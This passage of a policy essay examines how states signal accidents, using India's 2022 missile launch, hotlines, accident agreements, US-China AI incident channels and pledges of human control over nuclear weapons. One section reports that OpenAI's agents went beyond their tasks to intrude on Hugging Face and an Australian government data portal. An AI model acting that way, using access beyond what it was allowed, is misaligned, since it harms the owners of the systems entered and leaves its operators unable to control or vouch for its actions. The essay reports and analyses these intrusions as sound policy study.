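Pakistan also asked why India had not told it immediately. The two armies have a hotline between their directors of military operations, but by Pakistan's account India said nothing until Pakistan had announced the crash. India may not have had time to give a warning during the missile's seven-minute flight, but that does not explain about two days of silence. India's officers may have been unsure where the missile had gone, or officials may have hoped to avoid embarrassment. Bloomberg reported, from unnamed sources, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in reply but held back because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong. If so, Pakistan made that decision before India had explained the launch.

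The physical evidence for an accident was fairly strong. India had fired one unarmed missile in peacetime, the missile hit nothing of military value, and no attack followed. The US State Department said on 14 March that it had no indication the launch was anything other than an accident.

The inquiry was less informative than it could have been, because India did not publish the full findings and no Pakistani investigator took part. It also changed the explanation from a technical malfunction to officers not following procedures. That is still compatible with an accident, but not following procedures could mean anything from forgetting a step to launching deliberately.

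One of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court, arguing that his training had covered maintenance and not operations. As reported, he did not claim that anyone had ordered the launch, although he had a strong motive to say that he had acted under orders. This makes his case useful evidence for outsiders judging whether the launch was ordered.

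### What a denial is worth

A state that launched a missile by accident would say that nobody had authorised the launch, but a state that had ordered a strike and wanted to avoid retaliation would probably say the same. The denial therefore hardly helps the victim tell an accident from an ordered strike.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival initially thinks a launch is as likely to have been ordered as not. An innocent state, meaning one that did not order the launch, would deny ordering it 99% of the time, and a guilty state would deny it 95% of the time. An innocent state would give notice before anyone asked 50% of the time, compared with 10% for a guilty one. An innocent state would visibly stand its forces down 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a guilty one.

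| What the rival has seen | Chance that the launch was not ordered |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the launch | 50% |
| A denial | about 51% |
| A denial, but no early notice | about 37% |
| A denial and early notice | about 84% |
| A denial, early notice and a stand-down | about 95% |

The denial changes the estimate by about one percentage point. Early notice changes it much more. Silence is only modest evidence that the act was ordered, because confused officials are often slow to call. In 2022, the facts about the missile outweighed India's silence.

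The table treats early notice and a stand-down as independent, which an attacker could exploit. A government planning a surprise attack might fire one missile, call at once to apologise, and use the delay to prepare the rest. A stand-down is more convincing if it would leave an attacker more vulnerable, for example if bombers return to their bases and mobile launchers to their garages, where the other side could destroy them. The victim must also be able to see the stand-down. A government may sincerely order its submarine crews to hold their fire, but satellite photographs would not show that it had.

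A guilty state has reason to refuse an open inquiry because foreign investigators might find the order, but so does an innocent one, since they would learn how its missiles work. That probably explains some of India's reluctance, and it makes refusing a joint inquiry only weak evidence of guilt.

Punishment is harder to interpret. Dismissing officers suggests the government disapproved of what they did, but it could also have dismissed them to protect itself. Like an inquiry, punishment usually comes months too late to affect the rival's decision whether to retaliate, though it may still affect how the rival interprets the next accident.

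When an officer fires without orders, the government has a further reason to blame equipment. Admitting what happened might clear the leader of having chosen war, but it would also reveal that the leader does not fully control the weapons, and the rival might reasonably fear another launch.

### Hotlines and accident agreements

States can give each other early notice only if they have a working channel before the crisis starts. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between their leaders. It carried text rather than speech, so each side had a written record and time to translate.

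War on the Rocks (2026) lists the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 among the hotline's uses. On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying to the ship only to investigate. Without that message, the Soviets might have detected the aircraft and guessed that the United States was joining the war. Although Kosygin could not verify Johnson's motives, he could check whether the aircraft only investigated.

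On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on accidental and unauthorised nuclear use. Each must tell the other immediately about an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The state that owns the weapon must try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each must also notify the other in advance of planned missile launches that will go beyond its territory in the other's direction.

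The agreement also applies to intrusions, although its drafters did not have hacking in mind. If a state's warning system shows signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war, that state must notify the other. The victim therefore has to speak first, possibly to the government it suspects. This gives an innocent government a chance to explain before the victim acts. But a victim may prefer to keep quiet, because notifying a guilty government would reveal that the intrusion had been detected.

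In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that exchange notices around the clock. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gives the other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to computer incidents. War on the Rocks counts President Obama's warning to President Putin about election interference, on 31 October 2016, as a use of the hotline, but press accounts at the time said it went through the centres.

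| Instrument | Latest public evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| US-Russian leaders' hotline, 1963 | The Kremlin said in November 2024 that a secure line existed but was not then in use |
| US-Soviet accident agreement, 1971 | No end date, and no announced withdrawal by either side |
| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | Russia used this channel in November 2024 to announce a missile launch |
| US-Soviet launch notices, 1988 | Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to give them |
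| India-Pakistan military hotline | The two armies used it in May 2025 to arrange a ceasefire |
| India-Pakistan notices of ballistic missile tests, 2005 | No announced withdrawal; cruise missiles such as the BrahMos are outside it |

In November 2024, Russia fired a new type of nuclear-capable missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said that Russia had notified it shortly beforehand through the risk reduction channel. The notice made American officers less likely to mistake the launch for the start of a nuclear attack. It was not evidence of who had ordered the launch, because the attack was plainly deliberate.

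These agreements are separate from New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, so the duty to give notice of launches survived when that treaty expired in February 2026. But states can easily abandon voluntary arrangements, and in 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. War on the Rocks points out that such arrangements are useful even when a state departs from them, because the departure may be an early warning. An unannounced launch is more suspicious if the state has always announced its tests.

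The notice also has to reach the people watching the screens, and Norway's did not in 1995. China has no comparable standing agreement with the United States. It gave the Pentagon some notice before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but it could choose not to next time. In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin pledged to hold talks on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

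### When the owner doesn't know

Comparing guilty and innocent states assumes that each knows what it did, but a government that uses autonomous software might not. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026. On 20 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found that its *agents*, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, were probably responsible. If OpenAI had honestly denied responsibility on 17 July, it would probably have been wrong.

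Four days is quick for an investigation of this kind, and OpenAI had its own records to search. Four days would be much too long for a government that had found an intruder in its missile-warning network during a crisis. A denial from the other government would show, at best, what its officials believed about their software that day.

An agent that goes beyond its task is hard to place among the four explanations. It resembles a disobedient subordinate, because someone gave it a job and access to a network and it then did something else. It also resembles an accident, because perhaps no person wanted the result. The government that ran it could truthfully say that nobody ordered the intrusion and still be responsible for giving loose instructions. If a third party had taken control of the agent, its activity might look the same to the victim.

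In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Such an intrusion is plausible, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into an Australian government data portal.

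In September 2026, two participants in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing published proposals for this problem. The Straits Times describes both in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on a rival country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, she argues, and the victim might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

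If both governments obeyed the rule, an intrusion by software acting alone would have to be a malfunction or the work of someone else. But a victim can't tell from the intrusion whether a person started it, so it can't tell whether the rule is still being obeyed. In practice, the rule would help before any intrusion, by making each side restrict what its agents can reach. It would also remove an easy excuse, because a government that blamed its software would be admitting it had broken the agreement.

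Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes explicit red lines: AI should not decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and energy, finance and healthcare networks should also be protected. He also wants the United States and China to share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. That would build on the statement about nuclear decisions that Presidents Biden and Xi made in 2024.

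Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that defensive software could respond automatically to something suspicious, and that a rival could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Over the hotline, a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

"Still under investigation" is the most useful of these messages because it may be the only honest one in the first hours, but an attacker would also say it to gain time. A government could make it more believable by shutting down the suspected agents while the other side watched for the activity to stop. This wouldn't be conclusive, since an attacker that already had what it wanted could stop too, but the shutdown would at least limit the damage while both sides investigated.

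A hotline also requires someone to answer it. Chinese officials declined American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. For an AI incident, a hotline with that delay would be little faster than OpenAI's investigation. To reply sooner, lower-ranking officers would need advance permission to send a limited message, such as "we have seen it and are checking", without waiting for Xi.

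### The US-China incident channel

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI. Neither government has publicly endorsed the Brookings-Tsinghua proposals, and the channel may not be the kind of military hotline Jiang wants. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asked what counts as an "incident" and who sits at each end of the channel.

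Economic officials have led the US-China talks on AI so far. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place within the two countries' trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). They may be the right people to discuss stolen models or a market crash. But an intrusion into a warning network would concern military officers, who would need to know within minutes whether it was ordered, and a message that had to pass through a finance ministry might reach them too late.

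The Chinese and American militaries have channels separate from the AI channel. They held a fourth meeting on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes slow progress and differing views within the American administration. It is unclear whether the meetings or the memorandum will connect to the AI channel.

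Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. UDN later reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of that session, so whether it took place is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but UDN described the dialogue as a separate event still to come. The Vietnamese newspaper Hà Nội Mới, in *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*, reported that neither government has announced whether the incident channel is operating.

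## Promises of human control and whether they can be checked

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons as they adopt AI, or have at least endorsed the idea. The Arms Control Association, which collects these statements, lists none from Israel or North Korea. The wording matters because a promise that covers only one stage of the command chain still allows a state to automate the others.

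### One case, nine statements

Suppose software ranks the possible strikes and shows the president only the top one, which he approves 30 seconds later. Officers then check his identity, send the order and launch the missiles in the usual way. The table shows which stages each statement covers and whether this approval would satisfy it. Several of the statements come from reports to review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

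| Statement | Covers | Leaves out | 30-second approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, August 2022: actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Warning, advice, sending and carrying out the order | Anything a government considers not "critical" | Arguable |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024: "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The leader's decision | Warning, advice, message, launch | Passes |
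| US defence act for 2025, section 1638: "positive human actions in execution" | Message and launch | Warning and advice | Passes |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026: a human in the loop for "informing and executing" | Warning, advice, message, launch | How many people, and at which steps | Arguable |
| Russian report to the same conference: human judgment plays "a decisive role" | Nuclear weapons in general | Any particular stage | Probably passes |
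| French report to the same conference: refers back to the 2022 paper | As in 2022 | As in 2022 | Arguable |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025: humans take "ultimate responsibility" and control weapons | Weapons, and who answers for them | Warning and advice | Passes |
| India, February 2026: "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Decisions, perhaps including alerts | Warning, advice, message | Passes |
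| Pakistan, comment to the UN: "meaningful human control" over decisions on use | The decision | Warning and advice, unless "meaningful" takes them in | Arguable |

Only the statements that contain "informing" or "meaningful" give a critic grounds to object to the 30-second approval. Software chose which strike to show the president, and under the 2022 paper that choice is surely critical to informing him. The three governments could reply that people built the tool, set its weights and briefed the president, which counts as human involvement. A critic has much weaker grounds under the Biden-Xi statement, because a government could keep that promise even if software had also judged whether the attack was real.

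Section 1638 is the only statute among these texts. It applies mainly after the president has decided, although it also protects the validation of messages from command authorities. It is a statement of policy that AI "should not" compromise these safeguards, which is weaker than a ban.

The American wording has also changed. In October 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's report of May 2026 adds "in all cases" but drops "all actions critical to". The newer text might require only one person somewhere in the process of informing the president. The change may be only editorial, since the Association treats the report as reaffirming the policy.

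Britain made its own promise in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. This is stricter than a promise of human control. If a submarine commander opened a letter of last resort that told him to use his own judgement, the decision to launch would be under human control but not political control.

In its comment, Pakistan supports a principle and urges others to endorse it, but does not quite make a promise about its own forces. It did endorse the outcome document of a 2024 summit in South Korea, which repeats the phrase "informing and executing".

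AI is most likely to matter at the "informing" stage. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped to interpret large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He did not specify which tasks were nuclear. Retired Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan thinks the greatest danger may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", rather than from AI with authority over weapons (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026). If he is right, a promise of human control over the decision alone would not cover the stage where the danger is greatest.

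The main fault in the example is that the president saw only one option, not the 30 seconds. A president facing a surprise attack might get less than a minute of briefing even without AI. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, argues in New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that a decision-support tool might let a president with only minutes weigh alternatives more carefully than he can today. That is a fair point, but it applies to a tool that shows him several options.

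### The United Nations vote

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained. China is not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

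The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which is not legally binding, is broader than most of the national promises. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, whether or not they contain AI. It urges nuclear states to publish policies under which such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to voluntarily tell other states how they carry them out.

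France and Britain voted against the text, even though it quotes their own pledge with approval. One guess is that they objected to its opening line, which describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use. Another is that they did not want other states making demands about their command systems.

Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the US delegation feared "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. This is the American objection that reporters quote most, but it was to a resolution on military AI in general. The delegation probably had similar worries about the nuclear resolution.

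Diplomacy has produced little since. The NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the session that opened in September 2026, but there appear to be no reports of a new vote on it. At a conference in early December, 75 states that support the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control of those weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat.

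### The American memorandum of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable. The published text does not mention nuclear weapons. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may mention them.

The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove the human from the loop in actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. The policy remains in the report the administration had submitted to the NPT conference a month earlier, and section 1638 is still law. But agencies no longer have the public rule that applied most directly to the software they buy and build.

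The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This describes a human on the loop rather than in it. The definition may be adequate for a supply program, but it is a poor standard for a missile launch, which nobody can correct afterwards.

Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update its directive on autonomy in weapon systems. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary within a week, worried that a hurried revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. No revised directive appears to be public as of early December, so the January 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can read. That version governs autonomous functions in weapon systems and may not cover a program that ranks strikes for the president, so the secret annex could matter more for the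 30-second case.

Policy on conventional weapons is moving away from requiring approval for each action. Bloomberg saw targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* relays Bloomberg's report that the doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine does not concern nuclear forces, but the Arms Control Association says that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. Software that officers accept under the looser rule could then supply information for a nuclear decision.

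### What a vague promise is worth

In War on the Rocks, the American defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp call China's 2024 agreement "a valuable first step" and add that much work remains. Shanahan also considers it an important starting point. Even a vague promise has uses that don't depend on inspection. An officer who objects to a program can cite it, a legislator can ask how the government is keeping it, and a rival would learn something if the government withdrew it.

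Sceptics think the promises mostly forbid what nobody intends to do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, will not hand the launch decision to a machine. If so, promising to keep that decision does not constrain them. Another article in War on the Rocks warns that ruling out a machine takeover does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) had already criticised existing initiatives for not adequately addressing decision-support software.

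The sceptics are right about the Biden-Xi wording, but they overstate how safe the launch decision is from automation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, and serious American writers have proposed an automated response. The 2022 wording is more useful because a government that let software choose the options would at least have to explain itself. A promise can also do harm if officials treat it as a reason to stop asking questions.

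### Why inspectors can't settle it

Satellites can count missile silos, and digging a hidden one takes a long time. Inspectors have no comparable way to check software. Suppose a program can be set either to wait for an officer's approval or to proceed after 30 seconds unless the officer stops it. The officer is "in the loop" under the first setting and "on the loop" under the second. The computer, the room and the officer are the same either way, and a technician could change the setting in seconds and change it back before an inspection.

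Inspectors could record a program's *fingerprint*, a short number calculated from all its code and settings, and check on a later visit that it still matches. A match would show that the inspected copy had not changed, but not that it was the copy connected to the missiles, because a state can make any number of copies.

Inspection is also dangerous for an honest state, because anyone who could read its warning software would learn what the software treats as an attack, and so how to fake or hide one. Refusing inspection, like refusing a joint inquiry after an accident, is therefore weak evidence of guilt. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control of each other's weapons. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) makes the difficulty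 of verification one of five principles for using AI in this field.

Even with complete access, inspectors could confirm that the program waits for a person to decide, but not that the person would ever say no.

### Making the promises testable

In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He worries about commanders who receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options", a situation close to the 30-second case. He wants a formal, ideally binding, commitment to human control and technical talks on how to carry it out. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) likewise argues that agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

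Agreeing on shared definitions would be the easiest first step. The Irregular Warfare Center, a Pentagon body, finds that the United States, Russia and China have not agreed on what meaningful human control means in operation. Americans also disagree among themselves about conventional weapons, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that the term has no clear legal definition. Negotiators could drop the word "meaningful" and list what must happen instead. For example, an approval might count only if the person had seen at least one alternative, including waiting, and knew which sensors had reported an attack. The 30-second approval would then clearly fail. Governments could agree to this without showing each other any code, though they would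 still have to trust each other to apply it.

Published test standards would let outsiders judge the test method even if the results stayed secret. Suppose a standard allows a warning tool to report a false attack in at most 1 case in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30,000 cases in a row without an error, since 0.9999 raised to the power 30,000 is about 0.05. The cases would have to be simulated, and an enemy would look for ones the testers had missed. Strictly, any change to the program restarts the count. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that certification of weapons that keep learning after deployment may stop being reliable once conditions change. A sensible standard would forbid such learning in nuclear warning. The June memorandum ordered standard test methods for national security AI within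 120 days, but called for publication only "where appropriate".

In *unilateral failure reviews*, each state would search its own system for ways it could go wrong and fix what it found, without needing foreign consent. The American investigations of the June 1980 false alarms did this well. Officials may go easy on themselves, so the reviewers should come from outside the command.

For a report published in October 2026, Congress's auditors questioned officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, none of them described as nuclear. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach those principles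 had filled three of its ten posts. If the Pentagon has this much trouble following its own guidelines, China can hardly expect to confirm that the United States is keeping a promise of human control.

Excluding AI from named functions would give engineers a clear rule. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* would keep AI out of automated retaliatory launch and describes fully autonomous nuclear weapons as highly risky. Kimball proposes "firebreaks", automatic barriers inside command systems that block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear use. A simple version would be a one-way connection that lets a planning tool display options but not reach the system that sends orders. A state's own auditors could test this barrier by trying to send something through it. The rule should name the function rather than the technology,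 because Perimeter could work with ordinary sensors and switches that nobody would call AI. Excluding AI from advice as well would be harder to justify, given Ford's argument, and officials would dispute which programs counted.

*More decision time* would reduce the danger from a rival's software without anyone having to inspect that software. Kimball proposes that nuclear states move away from plans for prompt retaliation and agree that the weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. A president who could wait for radar data or confirmed explosions would have less reason to accept the first option on a screen. More time would not add the options missing from that screen, so this proposal works best with a definition of human control that requires them. Critics also fear that states would race to put missiles back on alert in a crisis. Satellites might detect some of the changes, such as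 crews removing warheads from missiles in silos, but they could not check submarines at sea.
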